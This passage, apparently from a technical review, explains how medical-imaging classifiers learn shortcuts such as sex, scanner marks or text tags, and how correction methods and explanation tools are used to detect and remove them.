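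Models with similar scores can differ in how much they encode about a suspected feature. The researchers tried to predict patients' sex from z₁, the part of the internal representation meant for effusion. They were right for 85% of patients with the uncorrected model, 67% after rebalancing, and 52% with the mutual information method, compared with 50% for guessing. The last two models had almost the same AUROC, so the rebalanced model encoded sex without seeming to depend on it much. If another developer reused its internal representation to predict a different diagnosis, sex could become a shortcut again.

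### How the benefit changes with the correlation

Müller and Berens repeated the comparison with weaker and stronger associations, always testing on the inverted data. For the digits, correction made little difference until the shortcut agreed with the label in more than 85% of cases. At 98% agreement, the best methods improved the AUROC by about 0.25 to 0.30. On the eye scans, the benefit appeared at around 90% and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%.

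On the chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70% to 85% agreement, even though sex was the hardest of the three shortcuts to detect. This was probably because effusion was also the hardest of the three tasks. The disease was also hard for the photoacoustic models to detect, and a φ of 0.25, equivalent to 62.5% agreement, was enough to bias them.

On the X-rays, adversarial training without rebalancing became less effective when the association exceeded 90%, so a method that works for a mild association may fail for a strong one.

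The methods also differ in training time. On the X-rays, the uncorrected model took 6 minutes to train, the model using mutual information took 52, and the one using distance correlation with rebalancing took 3. On the digits, training with mutual information took more than eight hours, compared with one minute for the uncorrected model. These networks were small, and the same ratio would matter more for a large one.

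Rebalancing takes little effort, but it adds no new patients. If only a few women in the training set have an effusion, repeating their images many times may teach the model to recognise those particular women. Bender and colleagues balanced their data by leaving people out instead, and warn that this can make predictions noisier when data are scarce.

All of these methods also require knowing the value of the shortcut for the patients in the training set. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) tries to reduce this requirement. A "teacher" network is trained on a small, carefully chosen set of images without the shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the full, biased dataset, with a penalty whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies at several depths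 of the network, because shortcuts spread over the whole image appear in different layers from those confined to one spot. In many of the paper's tests, the student did about as well as a model trained on unbiased data. Someone still has to select the teacher's images, and can exclude only the shortcuts they know about or happen to avoid.

Another option is to alter the images during training so that the model can't rely on fine details. *Drop the shortcuts* reports that such augmentation improved fairness and made race harder to detect. Boland and colleagues caution that randomly covering parts of a medical image can hide signs of disease, which are often small and faint.

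### Removing real clinical signal

Suppose a disease affects 100 of 1,000 patients under 60 and 300 of 1,000 patients over 60. A perfect detector flags exactly those 400 patients. Anyone who saw only its results could guess a patient's age group correctly 60% of the time by guessing "over 60" for everyone flagged and "under 60" for everyone else.

Now suppose the developer requires the results to be independent of age, so the detector must flag the same share of each group. If it flags 200 patients in each, it raises at least 100 false alarms among the younger patients and misses at least 100 cases among the older ones. The perfect detector did not use age, but it failed this requirement because the disease is more common in older people.

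A developer can avoid this by requiring predictions to be independent of age only among patients with the same diagnosis. The perfect detector meets this requirement because it flags every sick patient and no healthy one in both age groups. Training on balanced data has a similar effect, because age and disease are unrelated in that data. But the model's predicted risks are then correct for the balanced data, and someone has to adjust them to the real disease rates before a doctor can use them.

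Even the weaker requirement can remove useful information. Boland and colleagues note that methods for separating features often assume the unwanted feature is irrelevant to the task. This is false for breast cancer, because sex directly affects the risk. Yang and colleagues say that in such cases a model's reliance on sex should match the true causal effect of sex. That is a sensible goal, but it requires an estimate of that effect, which the training data alone may not provide.

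Deciding whether to remove race is harder. Race may be related to disease through income, housing or access to care, and these relations differ between places and change over time. Removing race could make the model less accurate where the relation holds, but keeping it could cause errors elsewhere. Yang and colleagues leave this decision to the people who deploy the model.

### From planted shortcuts to real ones

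Researchers know what the shortcut is when they have planted it themselves, which also makes planted shortcuts useful for grading explanation tools. However, planted shortcuts tend to be stronger than the ones in ordinary data. Won and colleagues used a perfect association, and Müller and Berens mostly used 95%. By contrast, the natural age difference in Brown and colleagues' X-rays was only 3.1 years, and its effect on fairness was so small that they needed 125 models to detect it.

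Müller and Berens defend their choice to test extreme associations by citing the COVID-19 collections, where nearly all positive images came from one source. Such associations occur when developers combine data from several places. Their results are less informative about a single hospital with many weak associations. In their experiments on digits and eye scans, correction helped little when associations were weak.

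Real data also contain several shortcuts at once. Balancing one two-valued feature against a disease divides the patients into four groups. Balancing five such features together takes 64 groups, and the 295 people in the photoacoustic study would fill each with an average of fewer than five. If the developer balances only the most obvious feature, a model may switch to another that carries the same information. Corrections for stain and centre left a similar problem in pathology models. In the photoacoustic study, the team's corrections reduced the device marks without removing them, so a network could still identify the scanners perfectly.

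Often nobody has recorded the feature. Bender and colleagues could balance their data because they knew which scanner produced each image. They point out that a single scanner also changes over time, as its sensors wear out and technicians service it. If a study scans its patients one year and its healthy volunteers the next, changes in the scanner will predict the disease, even though every image has the same device label.

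## How explanation tools expose a shortcut

When nobody has recorded a feature, an explanation tool may suggest where to look. Some tools show which part of an image affected a prediction. Others show how much each entry in a record contributed, or what would have to change in an image to change the prediction. Because these tools show different things, one that reveals one shortcut clearly may miss another.

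### Heat maps

The simplest heat map uses the gradient of the model's output. For pixel i, this is

∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

where f(x) is the output for image x. The gradient measures how quickly the output rises as the pixel gets slightly brighter. Software calculates it for every pixel in one pass by running the network's arithmetic backwards, and colours the pixels with the largest values most strongly.

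A gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose a model's output rises with the brightness of a metal marker until it reaches 0.99 and then levels off. Making the marker slightly darker changes almost nothing, so its gradient is near zero, even if removing the marker would reverse the diagnosis. A variant called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a reference image b, such as a black one, and adding up the gradients on the way to the real image:

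(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. However, they depend on the reference image. If it is black, every black pixel gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ = bᵢ, so the map cannot highlight black padding at the edge of an X-ray.

Grad-CAM, another common method, works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. The layer consists of many coarse grids called channels, each of which responds to some pattern. Let Aᵏᵢⱼ be the value of channel k at row i and column j of a grid with Z cells. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each channel to get a weight, then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

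αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

mapᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

For example, one channel might respond to printed letters and have a weight of 0.8, while another responds to rib edges and has a weight of −0.1. In a corner with text, where the letter channel has a value of 5 and the rib channel 0, the map has a value of 4. Over the ribs, where the letter channel has a value of 0 and the rib channel 3, the total is −0.3 and the map shows nothing, so a viewer would see a bright corner and dark lungs.

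Heat maps drew attention to the left and right markers in the pneumonia and COVID-19 studies. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a post from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, gives an example from brain scans. It uses ReX, a tool that finds a part of the image sufficient on its own to produce the model's classification. In one scan, that part largely coincided with the tumour. In another, ReX highlighted the eyeball. The model classified both scans correctly, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Such errors are common enough in brain imaging that developers often delete the eyes and skull from scans before training.

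### Features without a location

Suppose a text marker covering 400 pixels raises a model's output by 0.4. If a heat map divides that effect equally among the pixels, each gets 0.001, and the marker stands out as a bright patch. If a slight brightening of the whole image has the same effect, each pixel in a 224 by 224 image gets about 0.000008, or 1/125 as much. The map is then almost uniform, and a viewer can't tell it from a map with no finding. If the software stretches the colours to make differences visible, any small remaining variation, perhaps along the ribs, may look like the explanation.

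A change in texture across the whole image causes the same difficulty. Overlapping features cause a different one, because a heat map shows where a model responds but not what it responds to. A chest drain crosses the lung, so when a map highlights part of the lung, the model could be detecting either the drain or the edge of the collapsed lung.

### Shapley values

Entries in a hospital record have names, so nobody has to guess what a highlighted entry is. The difficulty is dividing the credit among entries that occur together. Shapley values use a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Imagine revealing a patient's features one at a time and noting how much each changes the prediction we would expect. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

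φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that leaves out feature i. There are n features in total, and v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a sepsis model returns 1 if a doctor has ordered an antibiotic and 0 otherwise. In the data, half the patients have both a fever and an order, and half have neither, so the average output is 0.5. For a patient with both, the output is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 from the average to divide between the two features.

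The division of credit depends on how we fill in the features we don't yet know. The conditional version fills them in from patients who share the known features, which preserves correlations. Everyone with a fever also has an order, so learning of either one first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Whichever feature comes first gets the full 0.5, and the other gets nothing. Each comes first in half of the possible sequences, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the fever.

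The interventional version fills in unknown features from the whole population, independently of the known ones. Revealing the fever therefore leaves the chance of an order at one half, so the fever gets 0. Revealing the order raises the expected output by 0.5 whether it is revealed before or after the fever, so the order gets 0.5.

The table adds two other models that make the same predictions for every patient in these data.

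| What the model uses | Conditional credit (order / fever) | Interventional credit (order / fever) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.5 / 0 |
| Only the fever | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0 / 0.5 |
| The average of both | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.25 |

The conditional version measures how much a feature reveals about the model's output. Anyone who knows that one of these patients has a fever can predict an output of 1, even if the model uses only the order. The interventional version measures which inputs the model responds to, so it is the one to use when looking for a shortcut. If a patient with a fever arrived before a doctor had ordered anything, the model that uses the order would return 0, the one that uses the fever would return 1, and the third would return 0.5.

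Interventional credits can also be unreliable, because software calculates them by giving the model combinations of inputs that never occur in the data, such as an antibiotic order without a fever. A complicated model may respond erratically to these combinations, and its credits will then partly reflect those erratic responses.

Neither version describes the disease. A credit of 0 for fever doesn't mean that fever is unrelated to infection, and in this example fever may well be the reason the doctor ordered the antibiotic. CHAI describes a clinician who makes this kind of mistake after a tool reports that low blood pressure contributed most to a sepsis warning. The clinician concludes that sepsis has lowered the patient's blood pressure, which may be true, but the tool has explained only the model's output. CHAI advises against giving any causal reading to SHAP, the best-known software for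 Shapley values. This is clearly right for conditional credits, since they can go to a feature that the model ignores. Interventional credits reflect how the model responds to its inputs, but they don't show what would happen to the patient if those inputs changed.

Shapley values can also make a shortcut look unimportant by splitting its credit among several columns. If ten columns of a record all reflect the antibiotic order and the model averages them, each gets an interventional credit of 0.05. A ranked list could place all ten below a vital sign with a credit of 0.1, although together they account for 0.5. The investigator has to recognise that the columns belong together and add up their credits.

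Interventional credits add little to the graphs of an additive model, like the one in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia. They are more useful for a neural network, which has no such graphs. Forty features have about a trillion subsets, so calculating the credits exactly is rarely practical, and software usually estimates them from a sample.

### Counterfactual images of skin lesions

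Swapping the markers on two X-rays tests a feature someone already suspects, but a generative network can produce a counterfactual image that changes features nobody has thought of. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this method on five skin-lesion classifiers in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The fullest account is DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024).

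The five classifiers had to tell melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. Two came from smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeepDerm reproduced a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm was an academic model whose later version had European approval. The researchers built the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, to imitate the winner of a 2020 competition.

For each classifier, the researchers trained a generator to alter photographs so that the result resembled the original, was classified as real by a second network trained to detect fakes, and got the requested prediction from the classifier. An earlier version of the method could also change details that did not affect the classifier, and a viewer might have mistaken those changes for the explanation. The researchers therefore trained the generator to change an attribute only if doing so moved the prediction in the intended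 direction.

The generators produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each photograph. The photographs were either ordinary clinical pictures or dermoscopic images, which are taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers. After pairs with visible flaws or the wrong predictions were removed, two dermatologists independently examined thousands of pairs in random order. They judged which version looked more like a melanoma, without being told which was which, and described the differences in their own words.

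| Difference | Classifiers' response | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | A sign that dermatologists use |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | A sign that dermatologists use |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | A sign that dermatologists use |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in guidelines for diagnosing melanoma |
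| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant on clinical ones | May indicate the part of the body |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |

Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. The classifiers therefore relied partly on signs that a doctor would use. ModelDerm responded to darker pigmentation in the opposite way on dermoscopic images, probably because it was not trained on any.

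The surrounding skin also affected the predictions, often in opposite directions for different classifiers. Scanoma misclassified one harmless lesion as melanoma, partly because the skin around it lacked a fine net-like texture. DeGrave argues that heat maps would probably have missed most of the attributes in the study, because colour, texture and pigment patterns overlap or spread across the image.

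To test the effect of the pink tint, the researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by controlled amounts. As expected from the generated pairs, making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This supports the method as a whole and shows that a different camera or lamp could alter a diagnosis.

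The evidence about skin tone is less clear. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant predictions, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC. The classifier could have been responding to skin tone, poor lighting or shadow. The researchers could not separate these explanations, because the results of varying brightness directly depended on the method they used.

How often a difference appears in the pairs depends partly on how common the attribute is, how easily the generator can produce it, and whether a dermatologist notices it, so this frequency does not measure how strongly the attribute affects a classifier. The two dermatologists usually agreed on the direction of an effect but noted it at different rates. The generators may also be poor at changing a lesion's size, and they reveal little about rare features such as sutures. A feature that people have no concept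 for might appear in the images without anyone describing it.

Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a related framework at Google in which experts from several disciplines review generated images. This could help because dermatologists may not recognise camera artefacts and engineers may not recognise skin conditions. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* uses diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, to generate retinal images. Specialists found the images realistic, and the method could add signs of disease to an image of a healthy eye while preserving the patient's blood vessels, but it has not yet exposed a comparable shortcut.

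### Grouping heat maps

A developer who looks at only a few heat maps may never see an image that contains the shortcut. DeGrave notes that several groups building COVID-19 models reported only one to three maps each. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts a whole collection of heat maps into groups.

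The method starts with a heat map for every image in a class. Software measures how much each pair of maps differs and links the similar ones into a network. It then divides the network where there are few links, a technique called spectral clustering. A person looks through the groups, especially the unusual ones. When used on everyday photographs, the method showed that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

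The watermark was easy to find because it appeared in about the same place in each photograph. Suppose one skin image has a ruler at the top left and another has one at the bottom right, and each heat map highlights only the ruler. The maps share no highlighted pixels, so SpRAy treats them as entirely different. To solve this, researchers can group the attributions of a network's internal channels instead of the pixels. A channel that responds to rulers will have a high attribution in both images.

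Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches in *Ensuring medical AI safety*, using a network trained to recognise melanoma. Grouping the pixel maps picked out images with a dark circular microscope border, which is always in the same place, but scattered images with rulers across the groups. Grouping the internal attributions brought the images with rulers together.

The same study shows that grouping explanations can reveal a diffuse feature that a single heat map cannot. The researchers brightened some chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, so that brightness predicted the diagnosis. They easily found the brightened images by grouping the explanations. A person can see what the images in a group have in common, even if no single map shows it. When the researchers grouped the network's channels instead of the images, the brightness was not clearly visible.

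Looking for unusual groups can fail if a model uses the shortcut in most examples of a class, because the shortcut then looks normal. For this reason, timestamps planted on images of the digestive tract and noise planted in heart recordings did not always stand out. Pahde and colleagues recommend also examining the common groups to see what typical predictions depend on. An unusual group may also reflect a rare form of the disease instead of a shortcut.

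### From a suspicious group to a corrected model

Removing a shortcut usually requires knowing which training images contain it. Pahde and colleagues start from the suspicious group to find the rest. Their procedure extends an earlier framework called Reveal2Revise and has four stages: find a suspicious feature, describe it in terms of the network's internal values, correct the model, and test it again.

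For the second stage, they fit a simple classifier that separates the internal values of images with the feature from those of images without it. This gives a direction h, known as a concept activation vector. Any other image x gets the score

s = h · a(x)

where a(x) is the list of internal values for that image. A high score means that the image probably contains the feature. A person checks the highest-scoring images, corrects the labels and fits the direction again. This process found rulers in skin images and pacemakers in chest X-rays that earlier annotators had missed.

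The researchers tried the procedure on four medical datasets. ISIC 2019 contains skin images, in which plasters often appear near harmless lesions and rulers near malignant ones. HyperKvasir contains images of the digestive tract, and insertion tubes appear mostly in those without abnormalities. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, in which pacemakers are more common among patients with enlarged hearts. PTB-XL contains electrocardiograms. The researchers also planted an artificial feature in each dataset to measure the effect of a correction.

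The table gives ResNet-50's accuracy on clean test images and on images where the researchers added the planted feature to every class. The features were a microscope border on skin images, a timestamp on digestive-tract images and extra brightness on chest X-rays.

| Method | Skin, clean / altered | Digestive tract, clean / altered | Chest, clean / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.87 / 0.28 | 0.97 / 0.62 | 0.81 / 0.44 |
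| Penalise gradients in the marked area | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.82 | Not applicable |
| Penalise gradients along h | 0.86 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.82 / 0.79 |
| Delete values along h in every image | 0.82 / 0.59 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.76 |
| Delete values along h only when the feature is present | 0.87 / 0.60 | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

The penalty along the direction h worked best. During further training, it makes the model's output less sensitive to changes in that direction. Penalising gradients in a marked area needs an outline of the feature, so the researchers could not use that method for brightness.

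Deleting the values needs no further training, but deleting them in every image lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.97 to 0.83 for the digestive tract and from 0.81 to 0.72 for the chest. The direction probably also carried some real signs of disease, a problem that Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. Deleting the values only in images that seemed to contain the feature avoided this loss.

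Heat maps alone would have understated how well the best correction worked. For skin images, the share of attribution in the border area fell only from 55% to 42%, while accuracy on altered images rose from 0.28 to 0.76. Natural shortcuts may be harder to correct than these planted ones.

### Sparse autoencoders on chest X-rays

A concept activation vector describes a feature that someone has already found in a few images. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate a model's internal values into distinct features without any labels. This is useful because individual values can be confusing to interpret, since one value often responds to several unrelated things, such as a tube and a rib edge.

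Let z be the list of internal values for part of an image. The autoencoder converts it into a much longer list h, keeps only the k largest entries, and then tries to rebuild the original:

h = TopK(Wz + b)

ẑ = Dh

Training adjusts the matrices W and D and the offsets b to make ẑ as close to z as possible. Because only a few entries of h can be active at once, each entry tends to represent one recognisable pattern. A person or a language model can then name the pattern by looking at the images and regions that activate the entry most.

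Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied this to collapsed lungs and chest drains in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a preprint from the company Goodfire that has not been peer reviewed. They trained a diagnostic layer on top of an existing X-ray network. Half of the 1,152 training images showed both a collapsed lung and a drain, and the other half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly.

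The autoencoder turned each list of 768 internal values into 12,288 possible features, with 64 active at a time. A language model reviewed the 120 features that best separated the two groups and identified those that seemed unrelated to a collapsed lung. It found drains, electrode leads, text printed on the image and black padding at the border. The language model had no drain labels, and one version of its instructions did not mention drains.

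The researchers then penalised the diagnostic layer for relying on these features. They measured accuracy in whichever of four patient groups the model did worst on. One of these groups was patients with a collapsed lung but no drain. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% without any correction and 56.0% after training on data in which drains and collapsed lungs were unrelated. Several versions of the penalty reached at least 56.0%.

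The improvement suggests that the original layer used features connected with the drain. But each group had only 25 test patients, so the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% amounts to fewer than six patients. An accuracy of 56% is also only slightly better than guessing between two answers. The process still relied partly on drain labels, which the researchers used to choose the settings and to balance the images from which they calculated the penalty.

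An autoencoder shows what a network encodes, but a feature can separate the training groups without affecting the diagnosis. The names the language model gives to features are also guesses based on examples, so a feature named "drain" might respond to any thin bright line.

### An attention head and corner text

Many recent image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them in many parallel units called attention heads. For each patch, a head calculates a weight that determines how much information it takes from it. The weights add up to 1, so a head that weighted 196 patches equally would give each about 0.005.

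In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, another preprint without peer review, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined all 144 attention heads of a standard vision transformer on chest X-rays. In one image, a head in the eighth layer gave a weight of 0.346 to a single patch containing text in the top left corner. In 123 of 200 COVID-19 X-rays, the same head gave the corner more than twice as much weight as the centre.

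To test whether the text caused this, the researchers first covered the corner with a grey square. The head gave the corner even more weight, probably because the square contrasted with its surroundings. When they instead used software to fill the corner with texture from the surrounding image, the weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. The weight on the lungs rose by an average of 52% in images where the head had favoured the corner, and hardly changed in the others.

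This is good evidence that the head responds to text, but not that any diagnosis depends on it. When the researchers disabled the head in a model trained to recognise chest diseases, the predicted label changed in 4.9% of the images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% of the others. When they disabled two more heads that also focused narrowly on parts of the image, the figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%, again with no sign that images with corner text were particularly affected.

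Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. That is possible, but the results would look the same if the classifier ignored the text. The head already responded to corners in a network trained only on everyday photographs, so it may simply detect sharp contrast. Erasing the text and checking whether the predicted disease changed would have been more informative.

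### Testing what a tool suggests

In the skin-lesion study, counterfactual images suggested that the classifiers were using a pink tint. The team recognised the tint from dermatologists' descriptions as an effect of lighting or colour balance, then changed the colour of real images and found that the classifiers did use it.

A clinician has to judge the suggestion because the tools can't distinguish an irrelevant feature from an unfamiliar sign of disease. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the study's senior researchers, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the link a classifier had made between hair and the likelihood of melanoma was incorrect. Brown spots are harder to judge. Earlier work had suggested that classifiers used sun damage around a lesion to recognise certain precancerous patches. A later study found that sun damage also helped doctors diagnose those patches and was more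 common around melanomas than around harmless moles, so developers who removed every unexpected feature would have discarded useful information.

The clinician's verdict doesn't show whether the model uses the feature, and the best way to test that depends on the feature. An investigator can recolour a photograph or erase printed text, but can't remove a patient's age from an X-ray by editing one spot. A better test for age is to train models on data in which age and disease are correlated to different degrees. If erasing a hospital's typeface has no effect, the model may still recognise the hospital from the scanner's marks, so the investigator would have to change those as well before concluding that the model doesn't rely on which hospital the image came from.

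## Tests of whether tools and clinicians detect a known shortcut

Researchers can test whether an explanation tool, or a person using it, detects a shortcut by training a model to use one they chose. This is necessary because nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in an ordinary model, so nobody can count the ones a tool misses. Researchers also need to test the tool on a model that doesn't use the shortcut, since a tool that flags every model is useless.

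### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, built faulty and sound models for the same tasks. The main task was to sort children's hand X-rays into five stages of development, from infancy to after puberty. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of only the stage before puberty: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blur over the background. They did the same with knee X-rays, graded for arthritis, and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

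To confirm that a model used the signal, the researchers took images the model had not placed in the chosen class, added the signal, and counted how many the model then placed in that class. The share was above 85% for a faulty model, and below 10% for a sound model with every signal and class.

Four of the tools produced heat maps: plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image) and guided backpropagation (which discards negative values while working back through the network). The researchers compared the maps using a visual similarity score, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of scores across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

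| Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal alone | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.13 to 0.21 |
| Faulty and sound models on images without the signal | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Faulty and sound models on images with the signal | 0.51 to 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.51 |

The top row represents the case where an investigator already suspects the signal and chooses images that contain it. The maps detected the tag fairly well but not the blur.

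The middle row covers an investigator who suspects no shortcut and looks only at ordinary images. A high score is bad here because it means the faulty model's maps look like a sound model's. Guided backpropagation, the best method for confirming the tag, had the highest score in this row (0.75). The other three methods scored below 0.4, so their maps differed between the two models. But an investigator with only one model can't make this comparison, and two sound models trained from different random seeds might also produce different maps.

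The bottom row shows the false-alarm tests, in which the researchers put the tag on an image and gave it to a sound model. The maps often still highlighted the tag. Their similarity to the ideal map of the tag was 0.46 to 0.61, not far below the faulty model's 0.65 to 0.81. For the dog photographs, the similarity with plain gradients was higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that the prediction depends on the tag, but it is a reason to erase the tag and run the model again.

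The other two tools also depended on the investigator already suspecting the shortcut. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction responds to a concept, which the investigator supplies as a set of example images. When the concept was the tag or the stripes, TCAV distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones, and it was less prone to false alarms than the heat maps. It detected the blur poorly even when the researchers tested for it. When they supplied only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly for any of the signals.

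Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affected a given prediction. For a test image with the tag, the top-ranked training images contained more tags when the model was faulty. A common check on such rankings is whether the top images belong to the same class as the test image. But faulty models did better on this check, so an investigator who relied on it would have gained confidence in the wrong model.

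### Two hundred people judge a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

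| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had received both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. That is fair for the decision to deploy a model, but explanations also had a smaller effect on the ratings. Without a warning, people gave the faulty model a 3 when they saw any explanation and a 4 when they saw none. A developer with that much less confidence might investigate further. Doctors reading X-rays might do better than these participants because they know which parts of an image matter, or worse because few of them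 have trained a model.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. They built ideal heat maps for a simple task and compared them with maps of pure noise. On one measure (first table, top row), the ideal maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965.

They proposed training a classifier, in place of a human investigator, to identify faulty models from their explanations. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models, trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each, and tested it on explanations from the remaining 60, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On one set of computer-drawn shapes, the classifier identified faulty models from their heat maps with 99% to 100% accuracy. On another set, its accuracy was 72%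 to 83%. It did better than guessing even on heat maps for images that did not contain the signal and came from a class unconnected with it, where a person could see nothing wrong.

People can therefore overlook evidence of an unknown shortcut in heat maps. But a hospital would probably struggle to use this finding, because the classifier learned from 140 models already labelled as faulty or sound, and all the faulty ones used the same signal. An auditor usually has only one model, and anyone able to build such a collection would already know the shortcut.

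A summary of the whole model may be more practical, because the investigator doesn't have to pick the right image. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes a classifier that produces a summary picture for each diagnosis as well as explanations of single images. The researchers added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart, and it was clearly legible in the summary picture for that diagnosis. It also appeared faintly in the picture for edema (excess fluid in the lungs), which they had not targeted. They suggest this is because the two conditions tend to occur together. However, text is easy to recognize, and a shortcut such as blurring would leave no text to read. Developers also have to build the classifier this way from the start.

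### OSCAR: comparing where models look

A patient's sex does not appear as text on an X-ray, and a radiologist may not recognise the features a network uses to predict it. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, therefore compare heat maps with each other instead of asking a person to interpret them. Their method, OSCAR, uses three models. A is the model being audited, and S predicts the suspected attribute, such as sex. B is a baseline that predicts the disease and was trained on data in which sex and disease were roughly unrelated.

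OSCAR draws a heat map of each test image for each model, divides the image into regions, and ranks the regions by their average attribution. The median rank of each region over all the images gives one overall ranking per model. Let r_AS be the correlation between the rankings of A and S, and define r_AB and r_SB the same way. The main score is the partial correlation,

ρ = (r_AS − r_AB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

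which measures how far A and S agree about the important regions beyond what their resemblance to B would explain. Suppose r_AS is 0.72, which looks suspicious. If r_AB is 0.9 and r_SB is 0.8, their product is also 0.72, and the score is 0. The audited model and the sex model then agree only because both resemble the baseline, perhaps since all three concentrate on the middle of the chest.

In one experiment, the audited model learned to detect pleural effusion from 10,000 X-rays. Of these, 4,975 were of women with an effusion, 4,975 were of men without one, and only 25 each were of women without an effusion and men with one. Depending on how the researchers divided the image, the score was 0.90 to 0.92 for one network design and 0.76 to 0.80 for another. It was 0.89 in a similar experiment with brain scans, in which most of the Alzheimer's patients were men and most of the healthy people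 were women.

The researchers then made the exceptions more common in the effusion data, from 0.5% of the training images up to 40%, and the score fell towards zero. Measuring how strongly the model encoded sex would have been less informative. In the first network, the AUROC for reading sex from the internal values was 0.924 with the most biased data and 0.909 with balanced data. (In the second, it fell further, from 0.877 to 0.758.)

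OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the score. In a test on photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender was the shortcut, the map highlighted the lower part of the face. Reducing the influence of such regions raised the first network's accuracy in its worst group from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, the contributions were spread across the image, possibly because of the shadow of breast tissue. The same correction raised accuracy there only from 26% to 30%.

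OSCAR can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects, because someone has to name the attribute and know its value for the training patients. It also needs images that line up with one another, and two models can rely on the same region for different reasons. A developer with enough balanced data to train the baseline could simply compare accuracy between groups, which already showed the problem in these experiments, but OSCAR also shows where in the image the shortcut is.

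Like the tag and the blur, sex was almost perfectly correlated with the label in the main OSCAR experiments. Shortcuts are often weaker in ordinary data, so these tools may all miss more of them there.

### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

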